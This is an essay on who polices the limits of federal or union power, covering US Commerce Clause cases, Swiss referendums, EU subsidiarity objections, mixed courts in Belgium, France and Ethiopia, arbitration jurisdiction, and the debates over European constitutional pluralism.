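California voters legalised medical cannabis in 1996. Diane Monson grew her own, and Angel Raich got hers free from people who grew it for her. In 2002 federal agents destroyed Monson's six plants, although county officials had found that she was complying with state law. The two women argued that Congress could not ban cannabis that nobody sold and that never left the state.

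The Court rejected their argument by six votes to three in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Justice John Paul Stevens compared the plants to Filburn's wheat because cannabis grown at home could enter the illegal market or replace purchases from it, and Congress had chosen to control that market as a whole. He defined economic activity broadly enough to include producing and consuming a commodity, even for personal use. Justice Antonin Scalia, who had joined the majority in *Lopez*, agreed with the result because he thought the ban on home-grown cannabis was a necessary part of the larger scheme.

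*Raich* fits the exception that Rehnquist wrote into *Lopez*, since the federal drug laws regulate a national market, but it fits the purpose of the *Lopez* limit less well. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent that Congress could now escape the limit by writing broader laws. A ban on guns near schools would fail on its own but might survive as part of a comprehensive firearms statute. The comparison with *Wickard* is also imperfect. Filburn ran a commercial farm, the wheat law exempted small plantings, and the parties had agreed on detailed facts about the wheat market. In *Raich*, the Court had no comparable figures for medical cannabis and asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for its fears.

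Stevens suggested that the patients might do better in Congress, and in December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. Supporters of political safeguards expect this kind of correction, though it came nine years after the ruling.

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), twenty-six states challenged a law that required most Americans to have health insurance. The government argued that uninsured people affect interstate commerce because others pay for their care. Five justices concluded that the commerce power lets Congress regulate people who are already doing something, as Filburn was when he grew wheat, but not force them to start. A different majority nevertheless upheld the penalty for having no insurance as a tax. Congress voted in 2017 to reduce the penalty to zero.

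The same decision weakened Blackmun's evidence from federal grants. Seven justices held that Congress could not make a state expand Medicaid, the health programme for poor people, by threatening to withdraw its existing Medicaid funding. A state that depends on federal money is easier to pressure, so large grants can indicate a state's weakness as well as its influence.

### The critics of political safeguards

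Saikrishna Prakash and John Yoo, in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Federalism Theories*, object that the Constitution does not let courts exempt a whole subject from judicial review, least of all one as central as federalism. This is a strong reply to Choper, who wanted judges to stay out of federalism disputes almost entirely. It is weaker against the milder view that judges should defer to Congress in doubtful cases, since judges who defer can still reject an indefensible claim of power. Kramer also disputes the history, arguing that the founders expected ordinary politics to restrain Congress.

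Baker and Young (2001) criticise the double standard under which judges enforce individual rights strictly but leave federalism to politics. They also ask whom the states need protection from. Wechsler worried about the federal government taking power from the states, but a majority of states can also use Congress to impose its preferences on the rest. In that case, the states' representation in Congress causes the problem. California's medical cannabis patients faced federal prosecution partly because representatives of other states kept the ban in place.

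Supporters of Wechsler can answer that every federal law imposes the majority's view on someone. In *Hammer*, protecting the minority meant letting some states keep an advantage gained from child labour. The objection therefore does not show that judges should always side with the dissenting states, but it does show that a vote in Congress is poor evidence that the states have agreed to give something up, because the states that voted for a law may be giving up nothing they value.

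Voters' behavior is another reason to doubt the theory. Melnick (2005), in *The Federal Safeguards of Politics*, observes that most Americans ask which policy on health care or abortion is best, not which level of government should decide it. Politicians praise local control but drop it when it gets in their way. *Federalism and State Democracy*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that the theory is also undermined by research on "second-order" elections, in which people vote for state offices according to their opinion of the national parties. A governor who depends on the popularity of a national party may gain little by defending the state's powers against a president from the same party.

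This is a serious problem for Kramer, because the party ties that give state officials influence in Washington can also make them loyal to Washington. But the critics have not shown that judges do better. The tests in *Hammer* and *Carter* kept both levels of government from addressing problems that crossed state lines, and the limits in *Lopez* and *Sebelius* have changed few federal policies. *Morrison* did remove a remedy, against the wishes of most states. The American record supports a modest role for courts more than it supports either side's full theory.

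### Swiss statutes and the referendum

Switzerland goes further than *Garcia*. Article 190 of its constitution requires courts to apply federal statutes, even those that exceed the federation's constitutional powers. The courts may still strike down the laws of the cantons, the twenty-six member states. Parliament considered removing Article 190 in 2011 and 2012 but kept it.

Voters provide the check instead. Either 50,000 citizens or eight cantons can demand a national vote on a new federal statute within a hundred days of its publication, and a simple majority of voters can reject it. The cantons first forced such a vote over a federal tax package that would have cost them revenue. Eleven cantons joined the demand, and about two thirds of voters rejected the package in May 2004. Giving the federation a new power requires a constitutional amendment, which needs a majority of both voters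 and cantons.

Swiss voters can reject a law without rejecting anything else the government has done, which American voters usually cannot do. This answers part of Melnick's complaint. But Swiss voters are still deciding whether the law should take effect, not whether the federation had the power to make it, so a popular law that exceeds federal powers would probably survive.

The referendum also does not protect a region that is always in the minority. In 2012 Swiss voters narrowly approved an amendment that limits second homes to a fifth of the housing in any municipality. The Alpine canton of Valais, whose economy depends heavily on tourism, voted against it by almost three to one. The amendment lawfully changed the allocation of powers, and a majority of cantons approved it. But the result was also what Baker and Young fear, since most of the people who voted for the limit did not live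 where it would matter.

### National parliaments and EU proposals

Since December 2009, national parliaments in the EU have had eight weeks to formally object that a proposed law breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the Union should act only when its members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each country's parliament has two votes, divided between its chambers if it has two, making fifty-four votes across the twenty-seven member states.

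If objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, the Commission must reconsider. It may keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons. If objections reach a majority of the votes on a proposal under the ordinary legislative procedure and the Commission keeps it, either the European Parliament or 55 per cent of the governments in the Council can stop it on subsidiarity grounds. In the procedure's first fifteen years, national parliaments reached the lower threshold three times and never reached the higher one.

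In 2012 national parliaments cast nineteen votes, one more than they needed, against a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of political support, but denied that it had breached subsidiarity. The proposal needed every government's consent, so it might have failed anyway. In 2013 parliaments cast eighteen votes against a proposal for a European public prosecutor, when fourteen were enough. The Commission kept the proposal, and a group of willing states created the office in 2017 while others stayed out.

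The third case, in 2016, concerned workers whose employers send them temporarily to another member state. The Commission wanted them to receive the same pay as local workers under the host country's rules. Parliaments from eleven countries, ten of them in central and eastern Europe, cast twenty-two votes against the proposal, three more than necessary. The Commission kept the proposal, which became law in 2018. Hungary and Poland challenged the law before the EU Court and lost in 2020.

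The procedure leaves the decision with the Commission, which has already concluded that its own proposal complies. Parliaments consider whether the Union ought to act, which is a different question from whether it has the power to, although they often raised both. On posted workers, the Commission had a good argument for Union action, because rules for people who work across borders are hard to set country by country. That argument did not address the objectors' main grievance, that richer members were using a common rule to remove the price advantage of the objectors' workers.

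## An umpire drawn from both levels

National parliaments may object to an EU proposal, but the Commission then rules on the objection. The courts in Luxembourg and Karlsruhe have a similar weakness, since each belongs to one side of the dispute. An umpire with members from both levels would prevent either from judging its own powers alone.

Its supporters also expect losers to accept its rulings more readily. Suppose that a union and a province both claim control of a port, and the union's own court awards it to the union. The province can dismiss the ruling as biased. That would be harder if the province had chosen six of the twelve judges and two of those six had voted for the union. The reasoning might improve too. In *Egenberger*, the German judges relied only on German scholarship, and judges from other countries might have objected if they had sat on the same bench.

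These are predictions about how people behave, and few institutions test them directly. Existing mixed bodies tend to divide their seats between language groups, court systems or ethnic groups rather than between a central government and its members.

### Belgium's language parity

Belgium's Constitutional Court has ruled since 1985 on disputes between the federal government and the country's regions and language communities. It has six Dutch-speaking and six French-speaking judges. Each group consists of three jurists and three former members of parliament and elects its own president, according to a fact sheet from the Belgian House of Representatives. Popelier and Bielen (2019), in *How Courts Decide Federalism Disputes*, add that the federal parliament selects the judges by a two-thirds majority and that the parties share out the seats in proportion to their strength. The regions and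 communities choose none of the judges. Having equal numbers from each language group roughly makes up for this, because Belgian federalism is mainly an arrangement between the two groups.

Seven judges hear an ordinary case, so one language group has a majority of one. Any two of the seven can insist on the full court, according to the Belgian Constitutional Court's account of its procedure. The full court has equal numbers from each group, and the presiding judge has a casting vote. The two presidents take turns presiding, a year at a time from September. Three outvoted Dutch-speaking judges can therefore escape a bench with a French-speaking majority, but they may gain nothing if the presiding judge that year is French-speaking. Popelier and Bielen think the rotation encourages compromise, presumably because a group that exploits its casting vote can expect the same treatment a year later.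 The court publishes no dissents, so outsiders cannot check how often it splits by language.

Of the 621 disputes from 1985 to 2016 that Popelier and Bielen classified, the regions and communities won 48 per cent outright and the federation won 43 per cent. The court mostly left the challenged law in force, whoever had passed it. The federation won 73 per cent of the challenges to federal laws, and the regions and communities won 69 per cent of the challenges to theirs. But *Litigating Federalism* (2017) found that petitioners won more often when their political affiliation matched the judges' presumed preferences.

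The court's hardest case concerned Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district that joined bilingual Brussels to part of Dutch-speaking Flanders. French speakers in the Flemish suburbs could vote there for Brussels candidates. Flemish parties wanted to split the district, but French-speaking parties opposed this. In 1994 the court upheld the district as essential to the balance between the communities. In 2003, after an electoral reform had given the other provinces their own constituencies, the court again rejected the challenge but said the arrangement was unconstitutional. Graziadei (2015), in *Belgian Constitutional Court Upholds the “Essential Elements” of Power Sharing Deal*, calls this decision contorted and reports that politicians from the two communities disagreed about what it required.

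They needed nine years to agree on a split, and one government fell during that time. Parliament then wrote the essential parts of a related deal on the district's courts into the constitution, to keep judges from striking those parts down. In 2014 the Constitutional Court upheld most of that deal but annulled a rule that reserved the post of chief prosecutor in Brussels for a French speaker.

A court that needs wording acceptable to both groups may well produce ambiguous rulings, though only the judges know whether that is why the 2003 ruling was ambiguous. The ambiguity had serious consequences. But Flemish challengers who lost in 1994 returned to the same court in later years, which is some evidence that losers accept its authority.

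### The Tribunal des conflits

France has two court systems. The ordinary courts, under the Cour de cassation, hear criminal cases and disputes between private parties, while the administrative courts, under the Conseil d'État, hear most claims against public bodies. The Tribunal des conflits decides which system should hear a disputed case. In its modern form it dates from 1872 and has equal numbers of judges from the two supreme courts. Neither system ranks above the other, so the Tribunal is an umpire between equals rather than between levels.

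Until 2015 the minister of justice formally presided and voted if the judges tied. In the tribunal's most famous case, *Blanco* (1873), a father sued the state in the ordinary courts after a wagon from a state tobacco factory in Bordeaux injured his five-year-old daughter, Agnès Blanco. The judges split evenly, and the minister, Jules Dufaure, cast the deciding vote to send the case to the administrative courts. French law on the liability of public bodies grew out of that decision.

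Ministers rarely had to vote, but the last occasion, in 1997, showed the danger of giving them the tie-breaking vote. The police were keeping two stowaways on board a ship, and the government denied that a Paris civil court had jurisdiction. Jacques Toubon, the minister, broke the tie in the government's favour. Pierre Sargos, one of the judges, resigned in protest.

A 2015 law ended the minister's role. The eight judges now elect a president from among themselves, alternating between the two supreme courts. If a second deliberation also ends in a tie, two more judges from each court join them, though the resulting panel of twelve could also tie.

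The tribunal causes little political trouble, partly because the losing court system gives up only a category of cases, and the claimant still gets a hearing in the other system. A member state that loses a dispute over competence can no longer govern itself on that subject, so the French example is weak evidence of whether states would accept such losses.

### Ethiopia's House of Federation

Ethiopia's 1995 constitution leaves its interpretation to politicians in the House of Federation, the upper chamber of parliament. Every recognised nation, nationality and people has at least one seat, plus another for each million of its members, and in practice the regional councils choose the representatives. A council of eleven, most of them lawyers, examines each dispute and recommends an answer. The House then decides by a majority of those voting. The federal government has no seats, so formally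 the country's peoples judge the limits of central power. But a single coalition and its allies long controlled both the federal government and the regional councils, so the House had little reason to rule against the centre.

The House has handled some questions that would be awkward for judges, such as whether the Silte were a separate people. The state classed them as part of the Gurage people, but many Silte disagreed. The House provided for a referendum, and in 2001 the Silte voted overwhelmingly for separate recognition.

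The 2020 election was a harder test. The electoral board postponed it because of the pandemic, and the constitution was unclear about who would govern once parliament's term expired. In June the House voted 114 to 4 to extend the terms of the federal and regional governments. Its speaker, Keria Ibrahim, a member of the Tigray region's governing party, had resigned in protest two days earlier. Tigray held its own regional election in September, and the House declared it void. In October the House told the federal government to cut ties with Tigray's leaders, and war broke out in November.

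The war had deeper causes than a ruling on election dates. But Tigray rejected the House's ruling despite having seats there, because its rivals controlled the chamber. A few seats on the umpire do not help a group that expects to lose every important vote. Calhoun had the same fear for regions that are always outvoted.

### Twelve judges and a tied vote

Giving each side the same number of judges prevents one from outvoting the other, but it allows ties. Suppose six judges from a union and six from its member states must decide whether the union may regulate rents. If all the judges support their own side, the vote is six to six, and the result depends on the rule for ties.

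If the president comes from the union and has a casting vote, the union wins whenever its six judges vote for it. The member states need seven votes, so they must win over at least one union judge even with all six of their own. A rotating presidency gives each side this advantage in turn, so the outcome may depend on when a case is decided, and lawyers have a reason to hurry or delay it.

If ties go to the lower level, the advantage passes to the member states. A tied vote then means that the union lacks the power, so their six judges can defeat any union law. This rule fits the principle of conferral, under which the union must show that it has received a power.

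Before the panel can default to the existing rule, it must decide which rule that is, and its choice favors one side. The union can win by legislating first if the panel chooses the rent law already in force, but it loses if the panel chooses the division of powers before that law.

The size of the advantage depends on how often the panel ties. Suppose that each judge has a 90 per cent chance of supporting their own side, independently of the others. The panel ties when the same number of judges from each side vote against their own side. That number is zero in about 28 per cent of cases, one in 13 per cent, and two or more in 1 per cent. The panel therefore ties in 42 per cent of cases, and each side wins outright in 29 per cent. The union wins 71 per cent of cases if ties go in its favour and 29 per cent if they go against it.

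The rule for ties matters even when judges are not loyal to either level. If every judge were equally likely to vote either way, the panel would tie in about 23 per cent of cases. The union would then win 39 per cent of cases if ties went against it and 61 per cent if ties went in its favour. These figures are only illustrations, because real judges influence one another and many cases are clear. But in close cases between loyal blocs, the side that benefits from a tie wins.

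### From the Constitutional Council to the mixed chamber

The constitutional lawyer Joseph Weiler and several colleagues proposed a mixed umpire for Europe in 1995, after the German court's Maastricht judgment. They thought the boundary of the Union's powers was inherently uncertain, so choosing who decides mattered more than writing a better list of powers. Their Constitutional Council would have consisted of judges from the national constitutional courts, with the president of the EU Court as chair. Any member state or EU institution could have asked it to review a law that had been adopted but was not yet in force.

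Review before a law takes effect would stop an invalid law before anyone relied on it. But it would miss powers that grow later through court rulings or the way an institution applies the law. Csapodi (2022), in *Reconciling Jurisdictions in the European System of Constitutional Adjudication*, assumes that the Council could also have reviewed the EU Court's judgments, which does not fit easily with a procedure that ends before the law takes effect.

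Weiler returned to the idea with Daniel Sarmiento, a specialist in EU law, in *The EU Judiciary After Weiss* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), weeks after the German ruling on the ECB's bond purchases. They condemn the ruling but share part of the complaint behind it, since they think the EU Court resolves almost every doubt about competence in the Union's favour. They propose adding a mixed chamber of thirteen judges to the EU Court. Six would come from that court and six from the national constitutional or supreme courts in rotation, and the EU Court's president would preside. No EU judge who had taken part in the earlier ruling could sit.

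Once the EU Court had upheld the Union's power to adopt a measure, a national constitutional or supreme court, a government or a national parliament would have a year to challenge the measure before the chamber. The chamber would decide only whether the measure seriously breached the principle of conferral. If it did, the measure would be void throughout the Union. The chamber would stream its hearings. It would not publish dissents, because governments can decline to reappoint EU judges and might use that power to punish those who voted against them.

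Weiler and Sarmiento have changed the voting rule twice. At first they wanted to require at least eight votes, and perhaps nine, to uphold a measure. With eight, the six national judges could annul a measure even if all seven EU judges thought it lawful. With nine, five national judges would be enough. Both versions fit poorly with the test of a serious breach, because a minority could annul a measure even though most of the judges had found no such breach.

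A few weeks later, Weiler and Sarmiento replied to critics in a piece also titled *The EU Judiciary After Weiss*, in which they required only seven votes. The seven EU judges could then uphold a measure alone, which the original plan was meant to prevent. In *The Comeback of the Mixed Chamber* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), they required support from both groups but did not say what would happen if the groups disagreed. The national judges would have the last word if the measure then fell, and the EU judges would if it stood. The voting threshold therefore decides which group controls the result, although Weiler and Sarmiento had called it a second-order question.

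### Objections to a European chamber

Many critics asked what would stop a national court from defying the chamber too. Weiler and Sarmiento admit that nothing would, but they argue that every member would have to ratify the treaty creating the chamber, so constitutional objections would come out then and later defiance would look much less legitimate. They cite an Italian ruling of the 1970s, which they read as requiring a state that cannot accept EU law to change its constitution or leave. Christian Calliess, a German law professor, replied in a comment on the 2023 article that the chamber would inherit the EU Court's role, with no guarantee that anyone would accept its decisions. He preferred the non-binding chamber that a group of French and German experts had proposed that year. Weiler and Sarmiento think that judges take their work more seriously when their rulings are binding.

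The chamber also could not hear many of the disputes that prompted the idea. Weiler and Sarmiento's reply limits it to the validity of EU measures and excludes complaints that the EU Court has exceeded its powers. The Danish refusal in *Ajos* and the Czech one in *Holubec* were about that court's judgments, yet their 2023 article cites both conflicts as evidence that Europe needs the chamber.

Csapodi, who worked at a research centre in Budapest, would give the new body power over the EU Court's judgments as well. He would let only national judges vote, because he thinks doubt should count against the Union and fears that the EU Court's president would use a deciding vote in its favour. Judges from countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, plus one further judge, could annul a measure. This removes the EU judges' advantage but goes too far the other way, because judges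 from four large countries could strike down a law that the other twenty-three considered valid.

Others would change less. Władysław Jóźwicki, in Verfassungsblog's *Ultra vires and constitutional identity control* (2020), agrees with much of the plan but adds what he calls a "sequential model". By Csapodi's account, the chamber would, where possible, exempt only the state whose constitutional identity a measure violated and leave the measure in force elsewhere. Burkhard Hess, in a comment on the original plan, suggested that the EU Court hear more cases in small panels first, so that its Grand Chamber could reconsider unpopular rulings. Hess's change would be much easier to introduce, but it would not resolve the complaint that the EU Court judges the EU's own powers.

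A rotating chamber also depends on the independence of every national court that sends a judge. The original plan gave a seat to the president of the court that brought the case. Under that rule Julia Przyłębska, whose appointment as president of the Polish Tribunal the EU Court found irregular, could have voted in a Polish case. In November 2026, when the Tribunal had two rival leaders, someone would have had to decide which of them took the seat. Weiler and Sarmiento suggest that a judge who took no part in the national case could sit instead, or that each state could appoint a former president of one of its highest courts. Neither would keep out the nominee of a government that had taken control of its courts.

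A milder proposal has met the same objection. In June 2026 Charlie Weimers, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, published a draft report that would let national courts submit written observations before the EU Court ruled on competence or constitutional identity. Alberto Alemanno warns in *The Weimers Report and the Politicisation of Judicial Independence in the EU* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that this could give captured courts a veto in practice. That seems exaggerated, since the EU Court could reject the observations, but the danger is greater in a chamber where judges from captured courts vote.

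Someone must also decide whether a dispute is about competence. Lawyers can often present a complaint about rights or bad policy as one about competence. Weiler and Sarmiento would let the chamber decide, so it would rule on its own jurisdiction, as arbitrators do.

### Arbitration in two stages

Companies often agree in a contract to send disputes to private arbitrators instead of a court. On a typical panel of three, each party appoints one arbitrator and those two choose the third, so both appointees accept the person who breaks a tie. If they cannot agree, a court or another authority appoints the third. If the parties dispute whether the panel has jurisdiction, the arbitrators usually rule first and a court can review their ruling.

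The first stage depends on separability, the rule that an arbitration clause counts as an agreement separate from the contract around it. Suppose a buyer claims that the seller obtained the contract by fraud. If the clause became void along with the contract, a finding of fraud would remove the arbitrators' authority to make it. Separability lets them keep that authority even when they declare the contract void.

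The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law in 1985 as a template for national arbitration statutes. Article 16 contains both rules. Arbitrators may decide objections to their jurisdiction, including the objection that no valid arbitration agreement exists. A party must object no later than its statement of defence. If the arbitrators decide at the outset that they have jurisdiction, either party has thirty days to ask a court to settle the point, and the court's decision cannot be appealed. The arbitrators may continue with the case while the court decides.

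Separability does not help against someone who says he never agreed to arbitrate. In *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995), a firm that cleared stock trades was pursuing debts from the 1987 crash. Manuel Kaplan's investment company had signed a document with an arbitration clause, but Kaplan and his wife had not signed it personally. The arbitrators ruled against the couple. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that courts must decide for themselves whether people have agreed to arbitrate, unless there is clear and unmistakable evidence that they agreed to leave that question to the arbitrators. Arguing their objection before the panel did not mean the Kaplans had accepted its power to rule on it.

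Both sides in the European dispute can use these rules. Separability suggests that a national court cannot escape the EU Court's jurisdiction merely by calling an EU measure void, because the states agreed separately to that jurisdiction. *First Options* helps the national courts, which can say that the treaties contain no clear agreement to let the EU Court settle the limits of its own authority. A constitutional court that refers a question to Luxembourg could add that doing so does not concede the point. American contract law binds no one in this dispute, but it shows that the national position is not eccentric.

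Riedl's procedure also has the EU Court rule first and the national court review its answer. But arbitration has the advantage that the court reviewing an award does not owe its authority to either party or to the disputed contract. The EU has no such outside court above the EU Court and the national constitutional courts.

Even outside courts can disagree about whether a tribunal had jurisdiction. In 1996 a Saudi company, Dallah, agreed with a trust to provide housing in Mecca for Pakistani pilgrims. The Pakistani government had created the trust by a temporary ordinance, and the trust ceased to exist when the ordinance lapsed a few months later. Arbitrators in Paris decided that the government itself was a party to the contract and awarded Dallah about $20 million. In *Dallah v. Pakistan* (2010), the UK Supreme Court examined the question afresh under French law, concluded that the government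 had never been a party and refused to enforce the award. Lord Mance wrote that the arbitrators' own view of their jurisdiction had "no legal or evidential value" on this point. In February 2011 the Paris Court of Appeal, applying the same French law, reached the opposite conclusion and let the award stand. Each ruling applied only in its own country, so Dallah's award was valid in France but unenforceable in England.

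## Leaving the last word open

The French and English legal systems can live with their disagreement over Dallah's award, and constitutional pluralists think the European Union and its members can live with a similar one. The EU Court and the national constitutional courts both claim the last word on the Union's powers. Pluralists would let both claims stand and rely on each side to assert its own claim with restraint.

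This is harder inside the EU, because a Danish judge has to apply Danish and EU law to the same employer in the same case. Pluralists need to explain what that judge should do when the two conflict, and their answers differ.

### Four versions of pluralism

Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, opened the discussion in 1993 with the article "Beyond the Sovereign State". He observed that Danish and EU officials each identify the law of their own system by that system's tests, and that each system recognises the other without being subordinate to it. A Danish judge and an EU judge can therefore give opposite answers about who has the last word, and each can be right within their own system. MacCormick saw no third system from which to correct either of them. He expected careful judges to avoid most conflicts and politicians to resolve the rest.

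By 1999 MacCormick had moved to a milder view, on which international law binds both the Union and its members, so a deadlock between their courts could go to an international tribunal. That makes the theory easier to apply but gives up much of what was distinctive about it, because the tribunal would have the last word. *Legal Pluralism in the European Union*, a chapter on MacCormick's work, rates his theory the most sophisticated attempt yet to get past the opposition between a European and a national view, but objects that it offers no adequate framework for deciding conflicts between the two.

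Miguel Poiares Maduro, a Portuguese lawyer and former Advocate General at the EU Court, argues that the question of final authority is open and should stay open. He explains in *Three Claims of Constitutional Pluralism* that national democracies make decisions that hurt foreigners who have no vote there, and are hurt by decisions made abroad. EU law makes each member take the others' interests into account and gives them joint control over problems that none can handle alone. It can also weaken a domestic lobby's influence on national policy. National constitutions guard against the Union gaining too much power. Because each level corrects failures in the other, he would not place either above the other.

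This is a good argument for having two levels, but it does not show that they need no final arbiter. The levels of a federation also correct each other, yet most federations have a supreme court. Poiares Maduro answers that divided government keeps the question of "who decides who decides" open even within a single state, even when the constitution appears to settle it. The history of the American commerce power gives him some support, since the Supreme Court gave up most of its control over the limits of that power in 1937 and took some of it back in 1995.

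He also proposes rules of conduct for the courts, which he calls contrapunctual law, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. Each court keeps its own constitution as its starting point, but it should respect the other order's identity and fit its rulings to those of the EU Court and the other national courts. It should also justify any refusal on grounds it would accept from every other national court. This last rule is the most demanding, because a German court that releases the Bundesbank from a bond programme must accept an Italian court releasing the Bank of Italy for the same kind of reason.

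Courts propose these rules through the way they decide cases, and a proposal becomes a rule when other courts adopt it, without anyone imposing it. The critic Pavlos Eleftheriadis thinks such rules need a common institution behind them, which would bring back a single authority. Poiares Maduro is right that customs can develop without a legislator, but a custom does little to restrain a court that has decided to ignore it.

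Mattias Kumm, a German constitutional theorist, gives the judge more definite instructions. A national court should begin with a strong presumption in favour of applying EU law, even against its own constitution. The presumption gives way if the Union's protection of basic rights falls seriously short, or if the Union has plainly taken on something that its members should decide. It can also give way to a clear and specific national constitutional rule that expresses an essential commitment of the national community, because EU laws have weaker democratic backing than national constitutions. Under this test, the Danish judges in *Ajos* would probably have had to order the severance pay, since a clause allowing transfers of power "to a specified extent" is not specific about unwritten principles.

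Joseph Weiler, who has proposed mixed umpires for Europe since 1995, also developed the idea of constitutional tolerance. In a federal state, an outvoted region obeys because it belongs to the same people as the majority. Europeans are not one people, so when the French follow a rule that other nations adopted against their vote, they accept discipline from people who remain foreigners. Weiler sees moral value in this because each nation chooses to accept the discipline, again and again. A formal European constitution with unconditional supremacy would turn that choice into a duty.

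Weiler fits awkwardly among the pluralists. The umpires he proposed would have the last word, and in *Constitutional pluralism and loyal opposition*, Flynn (2021) counts one of Weiler's later essays among the attacks on pluralism. Weiler's idea also does more to explain why a nation might comply than when a court may refuse.

The four differ most over what should happen when restraint fails. MacCormick first left it to politics and later to international law. Kumm would tell the judge which law to apply in the case, so he thinks a conflict usually has a right answer, even if no court has the authority to impose it. Poiares Maduro relies on the practice that courts build up between them, and Weiler now wants a new court.

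Others would loosen the arrangement further. In *The Case for Pluralism in Postnational Law*, Krisch values pluralism because it is adaptable and leaves room to contest decisions. He does not claim that it is better than a constitutional order in every respect, and he bases his case largely on people's loyalty to more than one community. Goldoni thinks that pluralists have paid too much attention to courts and should also consider political institutions. The German bond dispute supports his view, because the Bundestag, the government and the central banks ended it.

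### The Solange decisions

Pluralists' best evidence is a dispute about fundamental rights that began when a German trading company lost part of a deposit. The company had a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal but did not export the full amount in time. A court in Frankfurt thought that the Community's deposit rules violated the Basic Law. The EU Court ruled in 1970 that a national constitution could not affect the validity of a Community act. But it said it would protect fundamental rights itself, drawing on the members' constitutional traditions, and it found no violation. The Frankfurt judges were not satisfied and took the matter to the German constitutional court.

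That court ruled on 29 May 1974, by five votes to three, that it would review Community measures against the rights in the Basic Law as long as the Community had no equivalent written catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament. The case is known as *Solange*, German for "as long as". The court then found nothing wrong with the deposit rules, so its threat had no immediate effect on the Community.

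On 22 October 1986, in a case about a refused licence to import preserved mushrooms from Taiwan, the German court reversed its condition. It would no longer review Community legislation against German fundamental rights as long as the EU Court generally protected rights to an essentially equal standard. The German court had first demanded a catalogue of rights, but it accepted this protection although the Community still had no catalogue. The Union proclaimed one in 2000, and it became binding in 2009.

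The dates do not quite fit the usual account that the German threat made the EU Court take rights seriously. The Court first mentioned fundamental rights in 1969, in a case about cheap butter for people on benefits. In *Nold*, decided two weeks before the 1974 German ruling, it said it could not uphold measures incompatible with rights that the members' constitutions protected. France had ratified the European Convention on Human Rights earlier that month. All the members were now parties to the Convention, so the Court could more easily use it as a guide.

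Other courts also applied pressure. Lower German courts had voiced doubts since the 1960s, and in December 1973 Italy's Constitutional Court reserved the right to object if Community law violated fundamental constitutional principles. *Federal Constitutional Court Rules for a Bright Future of Constitutional Pluralism* (2020) reports that national constitutional courts refused to accept the unconditional supremacy of EU law.

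The protection did become more thorough after 1974. The Community's political institutions pledged in 1977 to respect fundamental rights. In 1979, when a German grower challenged a ban on planting new vines, the EU Court compared the property clauses of three national constitutions before upholding the ban. Federico Mancini, a judge on the EU Court, wrote in 1989 that the German and Italian constitutional courts had forced the Court to develop rights protection. Sceptics have suggested that the Court mainly wanted to defend the primacy of its own law, but this is largely the same explanation, since the main threat to primacy came from national courts. The 1974 ruling probably strengthened and sped up a change that earlier national objections had started.

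*Solange* is a weaker precedent for disputes about competence. The German court demanded something that the EU Court could grant without losing much, because reviewing laws for rights violations gives a court more work and authority. To uphold a complaint that the Union has exceeded its powers, the EU Court would have to give up some of those powers.

A later Italian dispute is better evidence on this point because the EU Court did retreat. In *Taricco* (2015) it told Italian judges to disregard the time limits for prosecuting serious VAT fraud if those limits let offenders escape in a considerable number of cases. Italy's Constitutional Court thought this rule too vague for criminal law and objected that it gave judges a task that belonged to the legislature. It referred the problem back to the EU Court, politely suggested that the EU Court could not have meant its rule to override a supreme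 principle of the Italian constitution, and accepted that Italy could still be liable for failing to punish the fraud.

In December 2017 the EU Court replied that the reform was primarily a job for the legislature and that judges could not apply the rule to offences committed before the 2015 judgment. The Italian court went further in 2018 and held that the rule could never apply in Italy. Each court had moved some way towards the other, but the Italian court still took the last word. Flynn regards its conduct as a model of loyal opposition, though he allows that views will differ on the 2018 ruling.

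### Kelemen and Pech's objection

The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen and the lawyer Laurent Pech sharply criticize pluralism in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism*, calling it a "fudge" that worked only while every national court acted in good faith. They share the EU Court's worry that EU law would be applied unevenly, and point out that a government could escape an obligation by writing a contrary clause into its constitution.

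Kelemen and Pech add that constitutional pluralism attracts autocrats. In October 2016 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary held a referendum against an EU plan to relocate asylum seekers, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Two months later the Constitutional Court, which Orbán's party had captured, claimed the power to check EU measures against Hungary's "constitutional self-identity" and said it would define that identity case by case. In 2018 parliament amended the constitution to require every state body to protect this identity. The same year, the Polish government published a defence of its changes to the judiciary that invoked constitutional pluralism and praised MacCormick by name. Kelemen and Pech compare the theory to a dangerous product that its makers should recall. They would return to the EU Court's own account of primacy.

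The charge of abuse is the weaker part of their case. As Poland's association of judges pointed out, the government had made its changes by ordinary statutes that violated the Polish constitution, so it could hardly claim to be protecting that constitution from Brussels. A government prepared to do this would have found some other excuse. The pluralists also give it little excuse, since they ask both sides to accommodate each other. Poiares Maduro himself warned the EU Court in 2008 that member states might use constitutional identity to avoid EU law.

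Flynn proposes a two-part test for telling honest refusals from abusive ones. The first part is whether the national court is independent, based on evidence from bodies such as the Venice Commission. The second is how the court reasoned, including whether it engaged seriously with EU law, tried a reference to the EU Court and treated its own country as one equal member among others. Flynn's verdicts on five disputes follow.

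| Dispute | Independent court? | Adequate reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| *Taricco* (Italy) | Yes | Yes |
| *Ajos* (Denmark) | Yes | Yes |
| *Holubec* (Czech Republic) | Yes | No |
| ECB bonds (Germany) | Yes | Largely not |
| Constitutional identity (Hungary) | No | No |

With this test, a critic can condemn the Hungarian ruling without condemning every national refusal. The test does not answer the complaint about instability, because no one has authority to apply it. A captured court will not accept the Venice Commission's opinion of it, and two honest courts may disagree about whose reasoning was poor. In December 2025 the EU Court also rejected the distinction on which the test depends, when it told Poland that no national court may decide on its own what the limits of the Union's powers are.

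Bobić, in *Constitutional Pluralism Is Not Dead*, points to the courts' self-restraint instead. In her view the courts know they benefit from an open arrangement, and each can use its own procedures to keep a dispute from growing. She calls this an "auto-correct function". She was writing in 2017, after the first dispute over ECB bonds had ended without a clash. The German court's 2020 ruling fits her account badly, though its refusal a year later to enforce that ruling fits rather well.

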